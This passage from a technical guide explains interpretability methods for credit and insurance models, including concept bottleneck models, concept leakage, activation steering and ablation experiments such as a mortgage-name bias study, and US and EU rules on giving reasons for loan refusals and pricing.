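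The choice between independent and sequential training affects what happens when someone corrects a concept. Suppose the transactions reveal only part of the strain, so g estimates half the true value for everyone, giving the refused applicant 0.25 instead of 0.5. Independent training learns a weight of 4 from the true labels, while sequential training learns a weight of 8 to compensate for the low estimates.

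| Training | Default probability from the estimate of 0.25 | After a reviewer enters the true strain, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 26.9% | 50% |
| Sequential | 50% | 88.1% |

The sequential model gives the right answer until someone corrects its concept values, and then it gives a wrong one. The x-ray results show a weaker form of the same pattern. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others at first, but it was the most accurate once all ten concepts had their true values. A joint model with a very low λ became slightly less accurate when it received the true values.

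### Correcting a concept and rerunning the decision

A reviewer of the refused application would see a strain of 0.5, one missed payment and a default probability of 50%. Suppose she learns that the applicant's employer reimburses most of his card spending, and reassesses his strain as 0.1. She enters the new value and reruns only the second part of the model, which gives −3 + 0.4 + 1 = −1.6, or a default probability of 16.8%. This is below the 20% cut-off, so the application passes. She can work out that any strain below about 0.15 would have led to approval.

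Corrections like this helped on the x-rays, where replacing just two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But those replacements came from the dataset's labels. A loan officer's view of strain is less certain, and an officer with a sales target has a motive to understate it, so the lender should log every correction with its evidence.

As with any intervention on a model, a correction shows how the score changes, not what would happen to the borrower. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help predict arthritis without causing it.

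Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped less when the second part of the model, r, was linear than when it was a small neural network, although accuracy before any correction was similar. This is awkward for lenders, who would like r to be a simple weighted sum. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Who labels the concepts

Lenders and insurers collect outcome labels as borrowers default and policyholders claim, but they seldom record concepts, such as whether a borrower seemed overstretched. *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021) reports the same shortage of concept labels in payment fraud. The team had about 6 million payments with known outcomes, but people had labelled the concepts for only about 1,300.

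They filled the gap with the fraud team's existing rules. Experts drew up a taxonomy of fraud patterns, which supplied 14 concepts, and identified which concepts each rule implied. For example, a rule that fired when a customer tried several cards in a week implied both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Combining these rough labels with the manual ones improved concept prediction by 9.26% and fraud detection by 417.8% over a network trained on 842 manually labelled payments. The gain in fraud detection is weak evidence for the rough labels, because the larger dataset also supplied millions of accurate fraud outcomes.

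*DiConStruct* (2024) also used estimated concept labels for training and had fraud analysts label 2,643 transactions to evaluate the results. It argues for concepts defined by experts because automatically discovered ones can more easily be meaningless.

A lender could take rough labels from its credit policy, such as a rule that refers applicants for review when their instalments exceed 40% of income. An insurer could use its underwriters' rules on the condition of buildings. But the lender's model would then learn the policy's definition of financial strain, including the 40% threshold, and high concept accuracy would show only that the model agrees with the policy. Someone also has to decide which concepts to include and what counts as an example of each. If credit staff make those choices alone, compliance staff may later find that "unstable household" mostly means "recently divorced".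 Having two people label the same sample independently would at least show whether a definition is clear enough to use.

Concept labels can partly offset the effort of collecting them by reducing the amount of training data needed. In the x-ray task, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. The bird task showed no such reduction.

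### When a concept carries more than its name

Suppose a temporary job contract raises the log-odds of default by 1, but the lender's concept list doesn't include contracts. The model multiplies strain by 4, so joint training can reduce the prediction error by adding 0.25 to the strain of everyone on a temporary contract. If the baseline applicant had such a contract, the model would show a strain of 0.25 and a default probability of 11.9%. A reviewer who checked her finances would find no strain and enter zero, and the probability would fall to 4.7%. With a cut-off of 10%, this correct entry would turn a refusal into an acceptance, because it would also remove the contract's risk, which the reviewer never saw, from the prediction.

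Researchers call this leakage. The leaked information could as easily be a postcode or a proxy for ethnicity. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it with the concepts-task leakage score:

CTL_i = max( 0, [ I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y) ] / H(y) ).

Here c_i is the true value of concept i and ĉ_i is the model's estimate. H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is positive if the estimate predicts the outcome better than the true concept does. A companion score measures how much extra information each concept's estimate carries about the other concepts.

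Suppose there are four equally common types of borrower, and borrowers default if they are overstretched or have a temporary contract. The only named concept is "overstretched".

| Overstretched | Temporary contract | Defaults | Model's value for "overstretched" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model's concept values are correct for every borrower. But they also separate the first two types, so the model can predict every default. The true concept removes 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about default, and the model's values remove all 0.81, so the score is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62. If a reviewer replaces every value with the true 0 or 1, the model can no longer tell the first two types apart, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

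Parisini and colleagues found the same problem in trained models, and ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed it. On a synthetic table, two models each predicted about 99% of outcomes and more than 99% of concept values correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy, but the other ended up 30 percentage points below the accuracy attainable from the true concepts.

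The leakage score's correlation with the loss of accuracy after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight dataset versions. The score is therefore a useful warning but doesn't replace a correction test. Failing that test is clear evidence of leakage in a standard bottleneck, though a model can pass and still leak.

Developers can control some of the causes of leakage. Leakage increased when λ was low and when the concept units could take more varied values than the yes/no labels required. Leaving concepts out increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear second part that was too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

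A stricter remedy is to pass only yes/no values to a second part trained on the true labels. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that binary values prevent leakage but reduce accuracy. In the credit model, two applicants with one missed payment each and strains of 0.1 and 0.5 would get the same score, although their probabilities should be 16.8% and 50%.

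Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers, which can hold much more information than a single value. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment on the bird data in which such models kept essentially the same accuracy after their developers removed up to 90% of the concepts. This means that the named concepts explain little of the decision.

Parisini and colleagues advise developers to try predicting the outcome from the true concept labels before building a bottleneck, using several models from linear to flexible. If even the flexible models predict poorly, the concept list is incomplete. For credit, the right comparison is a model that uses all the features, because many defaults follow events such as illness that no application could reveal.

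### Versions for tables

Most of this research uses images, where a wing or a bone spur is an obvious candidate for a concept. *TabCBM* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2023) offered the first definition of a concept for tabular data. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) summarises that definition as a nonlinear function of a group of correlated features. Strain fits this definition if card use and debt tend to rise together. TabCBM can learn concepts with some labels or none, and experts can correct them. It recovered known concepts in synthetic data, but someone still has to name any concept it learns without labels.

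Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, attach the names automatically. They train the model in four steps:

1. They train an ordinary neural network on the table.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite its last hidden layer as a few active units.
3. They freeze both and refit the decision layer on the autoencoder's reconstruction.
4. They multiply the decoder's weights by the decision layer's weights, so that the output becomes a weighted sum of the autoencoder's units.

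A separate program then looks for a short rule that describes when each unit is strongly active. The table below reports macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight.

| Model | German Credit | Customer churn | Forest cover | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.701 | 0.601 | 0.476 | 0.224 |
| Decision tree | 0.645 | 0.735 | 0.844 | 0.448 |
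| XNNTab | 0.700 | 0.752 | 0.878 | 0.634 |
| XGBoost | 0.716 | 0.750 | 0.942 | 0.638 |

On the customer churn and gesture data, XNNTab roughly matched XGBoost and clearly beat logistic regression. On German Credit, it did no better than logistic regression, which lenders already use. With only 1,000 borrowers, even XGBoost's lead of 0.016 could be noise. XNNTab's explanations were also no simpler, since an average credit decision involved 19 active rules with about 55 conditions in total, while a scorecard for the same data has 20 features. The comparison also omits additive models such as the explainable boosting machine, which would be the natural competitor.

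The rules also only partly describe the units that make the decision. On a dataset about people's incomes, the published examples covered between 24% and 82% of the cases in which a unit was strongly active. Some units have no rule but still affect the output. Three of the rules described unmarried people with limited education under slightly different age limits, so a young applicant could receive effectively the same reason three times. The rules do show that the model uses marital status and age, which a lender would want to know.

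De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, find units with a sparse autoencoder and have a multimodal language model name them. They treat each name as a hypothesis and don't use the units themselves to make decisions. Instead, they have the language model label about 1,000 images for each name and train a new bottleneck on those labels, so that each concept has to match its name. They tested only on images, and report higher accuracy than earlier bottlenecks that use equally few concepts per decision. They also cite a finding that a bottleneck can be about as accurate when random words replace its concepts, so accuracy is not evidence that the names mean anything.

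### Additive models and constrained scorecards

A lender that wants readable parts may not need learned concepts, because it can print the curves of an additive model. Schwartz and colleagues compared one such model, the explainable boosting machine, with logistic regression and XGBoost on LendingClub loans, and tested all three on later loans. With all the features, the area under the ROC curve was 0.674 for the additive model, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression. With 20 features, the additive model still scored 0.672. They did not tune the models extensively, so the ranking is uncertain, but the additive model showed no loss of accuracy. The gap between XGBoost and logistic regression equals 0.7 points on the Gini index, much less than the 3 points that Visani and colleagues found on Italian records, so how much accuracy a simpler model loses depends on the data.

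Curves for single features can't represent strain exactly. If utilisation (u) and the debt ratio (d) are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, the best approximation using one curve for each is u²/2 + d²/2 − 1/6, which accounts for 80% of the variation in strain. Someone with u = 0.9, d = 0.1 and no missed payments has no strain and a true default probability of 4.7%, but the curves give 11.6%, enough for a refusal at a cut-off of 10%.

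Adding a surface for the pair corrects this error, but the surface can be misread on its own. For an applicant with no card use and no debt, it would add 0.67 to the log-odds only because the rest of the model had put the score 0.67 too low. Schwartz and colleagues found a surface on which small loans to high earners looked riskier than large loans to low earners, which they considered contrary to financial sense. Such a surface may only be correcting the two separate curves, so a validator should add it to them before judging it. In their data, nine surfaces improved the F1 score by at most 0.4%, and Schwartz and colleagues suggest that lenders can sometimes leave out all the surfaces.

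Constrained scorecards can also group features under names. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) built one from about 10,000 home-equity credit applications. Their model scores each meaningful group of features on a "subscale" and combines these scores into the final risk. FICO, the credit-scoring company that supplied the data, likewise groups its own scores into five categories, with payment history counting for 35% and amounts owed for 30%.

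Within a subscale, each feature adds points through a series of thresholds. An applicant with an external risk score of 33, where higher is safer, falls below all four thresholds and receives 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 points. A constant of −1.094 for having a score on record brings the total to 1.799. The developers don't allow negative points for falling below a threshold, so a better external score can never raise the estimated risk.

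The subscales resemble a bottleneck, but they need no concept labels because their names come from the features they contain. A feature outside a subscale can't leak into it, although correlated features may still carry similar information. Chen, Lin and colleagues report that models of this kind can be as accurate as black boxes. An earlier account of their work, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), suggests that this is because most algorithms perform almost equally well when each feature is already meaningful.

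Features in letters and transaction records are not meaningful in this way, so a bottleneck is more useful for them. A lender could train a small bottleneck model to estimate financial strain and falling income from an applicant's letter, then use the two estimates as inputs to an ordinary scorecard. Loan officers could check each estimate against the letter and correct it. To limit leakage, the lender should fit the scorecard's weights using the officers' labels for these concepts, not the network's estimates.

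## Changing an internal concept and measuring the decision

A reviewer who disagrees with a concept bottleneck model's value for strain can enter a different one and rerun the decision. An ordinary network has no editable value for strain, so an analyst who believes that one of its units or directions represents the concept has to change the internal representation while the model runs and see whether the score changes.

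### Ablating, steering and swapping

The test has six steps:

1. Choose a concept and a layer, and locate the concept there with a probe or a sparse autoencoder.
2. Record the model's output for a set of cases, including some without the concept.
3. Change the concept in that layer and let the rest of the network finish the calculation.
4. Compare the new outputs with the old ones, and count the decisions that change.
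5. Repeat the change with placebo directions that should have no effect.
6. Check for side effects on other concepts and on unrelated questions.

Ablation removes the concept by setting it to zero or to its average over past applicants. Steering adds a multiple of the concept direction to the representation. Swapping, also called activation patching, copies the concept's value from another applicant's run. The table shows each operation applied to the refused applicant in the strain network, whose hidden layer contains only strain and missed payments.

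| Operation | Strain afterwards | Log-odds | Default probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Ablation to zero | 0 | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Ablation to a portfolio average of 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.8 | 14.2% |
| Steering by −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 40.1% |
| Swap with an applicant whose strain is 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 31.0% |

Zero is a sensible value for strain because many applicants have none. But a unit in a trained network may not be zero for any real case. The average is then safer, because training fitted the later layers to values near it.

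The change in log-odds and the number of changed decisions can give different impressions of how large an effect is. With a cut-off of 20%, removing a strain of 0.02 from an applicant at 21% takes her to 19.7% and gets her accepted. Removing a strain of 0.4 from an applicant at 90% takes him to 64.5%, so he is still refused, even though the change in his log-odds is much larger.

Steering replaces the layer's numbers a with a + αv, where v is the concept direction and α is the strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes two common ways to obtain v. One uses the weights of a trained probe, and the other subtracts the average representation of cases without the concept from the average of cases with it. With the second method, a strength of 1 moves a case by the difference between the two averages.

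### Placebo directions and side effects

Any sufficiently large change to a layer will affect the output, so the analyst needs to compare the concept's effect with that of a meaningless change of the same size. The usual control is a change in a random direction, but this is a weak test. In a layer of 1,000 numbers, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction that affects the score most. If the score responds linearly, the effect of a random change averages only about 2.5% of the largest effect that a change of that size could have.

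A stricter placebo is built the same way as the concept direction. For falling income, the analyst could take letters that don't mention it, split them randomly into two groups, subtract one group's average from the other's and scale the result to the length of the real direction. If this placebo moves the score as much as the falling-income direction, the effect has little to do with income.

Side effects arise when a direction contains more than one concept, like the direction (0.8, −0.6) in the TCAV example. Moving the refused applicant back along it by 0.625 removes all his strain but also raises his missed payments from 1 to 1.375. His default probability falls to 16.5% instead of 11.9%, so the analyst would underestimate the effect of strain. Running a separate probe for missed payments before and after the change would let the analyst detect the problem. The analyst should also check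 that ablating strain doesn't change the scores of applicants who have none.

### Dividing the score among internal units

A large network has too many units to test every combination, so analysts need a way to choose candidates. Attribution can help if they apply it to internal units instead of features. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced conductance, the part of an integrated gradients attribution that flows through a given hidden unit. For unit h_j it is

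Cond_j = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h_j) × (dh_j/dα) dα,

where α now marks the position on the straight path from the baseline to the case. The formula multiplies the output's slope with respect to the unit by the change in the unit, and adds up the products along the path. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives an equivalence between this total and integrated gradients along the path that the unit's own value follows.

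In the strain network, strain has a conductance of 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and missed payments have 1.0. Of strain's 2.0, 1.33 comes from utilisation and 0.67 from the debt ratio, so an analyst can see both the intermediate concept and the inputs behind it. In the headroom network, headroom has a conductance of −1.6. Conductance can therefore distinguish two networks that input attributions cannot.

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) divides credit among concepts instead of units. It defines completeness as how well a set of concept scores accounts for the model's predictions, which is different from the completeness that SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy. Its method, ConceptSHAP, applies Shapley's rule to that measure. Suppose strain alone has a completeness of 0.6, missed payments alone 0.4 and the two together 0.9. Strain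 adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so it receives the average, 0.55, and missed payments receive the remaining 0.35.

ConceptSHAP can give a share to a concept that the network doesn't use. Suppose the analyst adds "worried tone" to the list, and tone always rises and falls with strain in the available letters. ConceptSHAP then gives tone and strain 0.28 each, even if only strain affects the score. In that case, steering along the tone direction alone would show that tone doesn't affect the score.

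Conductance is closer to the calculation, but its shares can also differ from the effect of removing a unit. Suppose a network stores strain in two units, both at 0.5 for the refused applicant and at 0 for the baseline applicant, and its next layer uses the larger value. Shapley's rule gives each unit 1.0 of strain's 2.0 points, but ablating one unit changes nothing because the other is still at 0.5. If the next layer used the smaller value, the shares would still be 1.0 each, but ablating either unit would remove all 2.0 points. Dhamdhere and colleagues used ablation to help evaluate conductance on an image classifier and a network that classifies reviews.

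Attribution is still a good way to choose which units to test. According to *CLaS-Bench* (2026), methods based on attribution or on labelled examples did better than sparse autoencoder units at finding causally important components in MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. An analyst can rank units by conductance, ablate the highest-ranked ones individually and together, and keep those whose removal has the expected effect.

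### Applicants' names in a mortgage model

The most relevant test for lenders so far comes from a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) asked whether a language model that treats Black and White applicants alike also ignores race internally. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans.

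The main model was Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google with 48 layers. The software allowed it only two answers, approve or deny. It approved applicants with high credit scores more often, as an underwriter would, and its decisions showed no sign of racial bias. It approved 27.27% of applicants with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black name (p = 0.83).

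The researchers then compared the model's internal representations at the last token, where it produces its answer. For each layer, they subtracted the representation of the White-named application from that of the Black-named one and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of the average vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

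One experiment added multiples of the vector to the model's activations for 100 pairs of applications to test whether the difference could affect decisions. Before steering, the model had approved 32 of the White-named applicants. Steering towards the Black-named average at layers 18 to 24, with a strength of 40, turned nearly all of these approvals into denials. Steering at early or late layers had little effect.

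Steering in the opposite direction, towards the White-named average, rarely turned refusals of Black-named applicants into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a bias that works in one direction. However, the comparison changes both the direction of steering and the starting decision. Refused White-named applicants steered towards the Black-named average rarely became approvals either, so the model may be easier to push into a refusal than out of one. It refused about 73% of all applicants, and many of them may have been far from approval. Comparing approved applicants from both groups, each steered towards the other group, would avoid this problem. The design included that comparison, but the draft describes its result too unclearly to settle the question.

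The late layers hold the largest difference between the groups, but steering them barely changes the decision. To test whether that difference was noise, the researchers added vectors from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals with a multiplier of only 10. The researchers conclude that the late layers carry information that could affect the decision. But that vector comes from the layers where the difference is greatest, so the lower multiplier doesn't necessarily mean a smaller change to the activations.

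As a placebo, they built vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group. These vectors reversed far fewer approvals, which suggests that a change of name alone is not enough. But they were also much shorter than the between-race vector, and the draft doesn't mention rescaling them to match, so part of the difference may come from their length.

Two other models also approved both groups about equally while representing them differently. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best in later layers and was most effective on Black-named applicants, the reverse of Gemma's pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering didn't reliably reverse decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below one half, which suggests steering had damaged the model's ability to answer at all. A lender can't assume a result for one model holds for another.

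Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for race with sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma. They ranked the units by how much their activity differed between the two groups after controlling for the credit features. None of the highest-ranked units had a racial meaning. Race may be spread over many units, or autoencoders with about 16,000 units may be too small to isolate it. Either way, an auditor who only searched the unit names for "race" would have found nothing.

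### Whether strong steering reflects ordinary use

In the mortgage study, a strength of 1 corresponds to the average difference between the two groups of names. The near-total reversal required a strength of 40. The vector was about 1% as large as a single application's representation, so at that strength it added a change about 40% as large as the representation. No change of name would alter the representation that much. The approval rates show that decisions hardly differ after a natural change of name.

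A simple case shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a unit t is 0 for one group of names and 1 for the other, and the network adds max(0, t − 5) to the log-odds of default. This term is 0 for both groups, so no real name affects any score. An analyst who sets t to 40 adds 35 to the log-odds and turns every approval into a refusal. The experiment correctly shows that the network can respond to t, but it does so only at values that no application produces.

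Research on other tasks suggests that strong edits often take a network outside its normal range. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model's representations of different number distributions lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line moved its predictions far from any distribution of the intended kind, while steering along the curve kept them closer to the target. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes attempts to erase concepts from image generators with sparse autoencoders. At a typical edit strength, 45% to 100% of the edited representations were outside the normal size range, depending on the autoencoder.

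An analyst can address this by testing a series of strengths that includes 1 and reporting where decisions start to change. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a design that would suit a lender. It compares steering at the strength chosen for the greatest effect, steering at the size of the model's natural change, and swapping in the representation from a real prompt. If only the strongest version works, the result is little evidence about ordinary decisions.

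Strong steering can still be useful as a stress test. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that a model may treat people equally because it suppresses information about race, not because it lacks that information. Later changes to the model could then weaken the suppression, as with the cancelling postcode units. Their experiment supports the claim that the information is present and could influence decisions, but it doesn't measure how likely the suppression is to weaken.

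### Changing a preference by steering or by prompt

An analyst could also change a concept through the prompt, such as by telling the model to be more cautious. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* compares the two approaches on Gemma-2-9B, which had to choose between US Treasuries and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The researchers either told the model to be more risk-averse by 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, or raised the activation of one autoencoder unit linked to caution.

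Steering and prompting both made the model favour Treasuries. The probability changed gradually with steering but jumped with prompts. The jumps also occurred with GPT-5.5, a much more capable model, so they weren't specific to Gemma. The prompt also changed the activity of units for other financial topics, in one case by about half as much as it changed the risk-aversion unit. That part of the comparison favours steering by design, because adjusting one unit doesn't change the others in the same layer. The change can still spread to other concepts in later layers.

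A question that risk aversion shouldn't affect gives better evidence. In one test, the model chose between two equally risky projects with net present values of $12 million and $7 million. Steering never changed its correct choice, but strong enough prompts made it choose the worse project. A lender that steers the concept of falling income could run a similar check, such as asking the model which of two loans has the lower interest rate.

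The same study shows why correcting an error by steering doesn't identify its cause. Given news from the 2008 financial crisis, the model wrongly predicted that the three-month Treasury bill rate would rise. Raising a unit for quantitative easing (large-scale bond buying by a central bank) made it predict a fall and mention the central bank's response. But the researchers already knew the right answer when they chose the unit. Similarly, if a credit model overestimated someone's risk, subtracting enough from its log-odds would correct the estimate whatever the cause of the error.

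They also compared the model's account of its reasoning with its internal activity. For 14 economic forecasts, the model assigned weights to the topics it considered relevant to each news article. The researchers estimated each topic's internal contribution by multiplying the activation of its units by the slope of the output. Across 46 topics, the two sets of figures agreed substantially for some forecasts but weren't significantly correlated for four. These results look more like partial agreement than the stark disconnect the researchers describe in their abstract. The researchers didn't ablate the units to confirm the estimated contributions, so errors in those estimates may also explain some of the disagreement.

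### How well steering works across many concepts

A few well-chosen examples can make steering look more dependable than it is. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two sizes of the language model Gemma-2. For detection, methods had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't. For steering, another language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

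| Method | Detection (area under the ROC curve) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, unit chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for changing them. Using labelled texts to choose autoencoder units greatly improved detection but not steering. This is strong evidence that the direction an analyst uses to detect a concept may not be the one that controls it. With every method, stronger steering also made the model worse at following instructions.

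Later work improved steering results with autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected units by their effect on the model's output and nearly tripled the steering score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, named units using topic tags from Stack Exchange forums. On several forums, steering came close to AxBench's published result for LoRA, a light form of retraining, but prompting still worked better. Prompting also improved with the new names, so some of the gain may come from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as a controlled form of damage to the model, better suited to research than to everyday use.

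Scores from different studies are not always comparable. On the smaller Gemma model, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA and 0.867 for a small trained shift in the representation. AxBench's own LoRA score on that model was about 0.64, but the later study used shorter responses and different instructions.

AxBench has its own limits. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that its concepts come from autoencoder units and are often very narrow. Jørgensen and Hansen also found responses that clearly contained the concept but received no points. More importantly for lenders, AxBench scores a method on whether it makes a concept appear in the text. Explaining a credit decision requires an intervention that changes one concept and leaves everything else alone, which is closer to what the risk-aversion experiment tested. A method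 with a low AxBench score could still do this, but the analyst would have to show that on the model in question.

### A steering direction that failed in a tabular network

Most evidence for steering comes from language models, but most credit data come in tables. Gupta and colleagues tried steering TabPFN-2.5, a network that predicts new cases from a table of past ones. They used the formula y = ab + c and looked for a direction that represented the multiplication. They subtracted the average representation of cases with b set to zero from the average representation of ordinary cases. They calculated the direction on 512 cases, chose the steering strength on another 256 and tested it on 256 more.

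Steering had practically no effect on the test cases, as was also true of random and shuffled directions. The direction was fairly consistent, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 between two separate sets of cases. Gupta and colleagues conclude that TabPFN has no fixed direction for the relationship because the model computes it afresh from each table.

Their figures fit another explanation, that the push was far too weak to change much. Averaging over cases shrank the difference by a factor of about 300, and the highest strength they tried was 10, so even the strongest push may have been only about a thirtieth of the typical difference for a single case. The experiment also covered only one formula and one way of finding a direction.

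Swapping did affect the network's predictions, but the results differed from those of ablation. When the researchers corrupted the inputs and then restored one attention head at a time, each of the three heads recovered a similar amount at its best layer. When they removed heads instead, only one removal changed the predictions much. Restoring a head shows that it carries useful information, while removing it shows whether the network still predicts well without it. A validator who runs only one of these tests could misjudge which parts of the network a credit decision depends on.

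## Giving reasons for a refusal or a price

A validator can ablate a unit or swap an activation in the model, but a refused applicant usually gets only a letter. United States and European Union law sets out what the lender has to explain.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required lenders to give reasons since Congress amended it in 1976. The detailed rules in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, apply to "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, closing an account or worsening its terms, and refusing to raise a credit limit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, lenders can state their reasons in the notice or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them.

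The lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. It is not enough to write that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. In its official interpretation of the regulation, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but they don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may therefore give "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

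*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes behind these rules. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and it wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short and to find errors in their records. A bare phrase such as "length of residence" may be accurate enough for the first purpose but of little help for the second.

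The CFPB later issued two circulars on complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. In the second, released in 2023, the CFPB (2024) warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on its sample form. For example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough if a model refused someone because of his profession, nor would "purchasing history" if a lender cut a credit line because of where the customer shopped.

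The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders lost the CFPB's examples and its stated approach to enforcement, but their duties did not change, because the circulars had never imposed legal requirements of their own. ECOA still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and Regulation B still requires them to give the principal reasons and describe them accurately. Under the regulation's notes on the sample forms, ticking the closest reason is still not enough if the lender didn't use that factor. Neither the statute nor the regulation exempts complex models. According to Shanklin and colleagues, a 2026 rule removed the effects test for discrimination from Regulation B but left the notice requirements in place.

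### Notices about prices and premiums

Someone who applies for a loan at 8% and accepts one at 12% has not suffered adverse action under Regulation B, because he accepted the lender's counteroffer. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) partly covers such cases. A lender that uses credit reports to set its prices must send a risk-based pricing notice to customers whose terms are materially worse than the best terms a substantial proportion of its customers get. It can instead give all applicants their credit scores, with some information about the scores.

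Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* notes that the FCRA also requires notices for adverse decisions about insurance. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that even a customer's first premium can count as an increase. The correct comparison is with what the insurer would have charged without considering the credit score. If a customer pays 442 but would have paid 362 had the insurer ignored her credit score, the insurer must notify her even if its average premium is 500.

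When a credit score contributes to an adverse decision, the company must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four. The statute requires the company to list these factors in order of importance "based on their effect on the credit score", but it doesn't specify how to measure that effect. SHAP ranks the credit model's features differently from a method that resets one feature at a time.

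These key factors explain the credit score, which often comes from another company. Because they don't explain the lender's own decision, disclosing them doesn't satisfy ECOA. A customer can receive an accurate list of the factors behind her score without learning how much the score added to her loan rate.

### The European Union

European lenders' duties come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted that right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

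The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

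The lender has to rerun the model with different inputs to find out how they would have changed the result. A list of factors alone can satisfy Regulation B, but it doesn't show this, and neither do the refused applicant's SHAP values of 1.4, 0.6 and 1.0.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

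Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the EU postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the chapter with those duties, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether applicants can rely on it yet. The data protection right doesn't depend on this timetable.

### Turning attributions into a list of reasons

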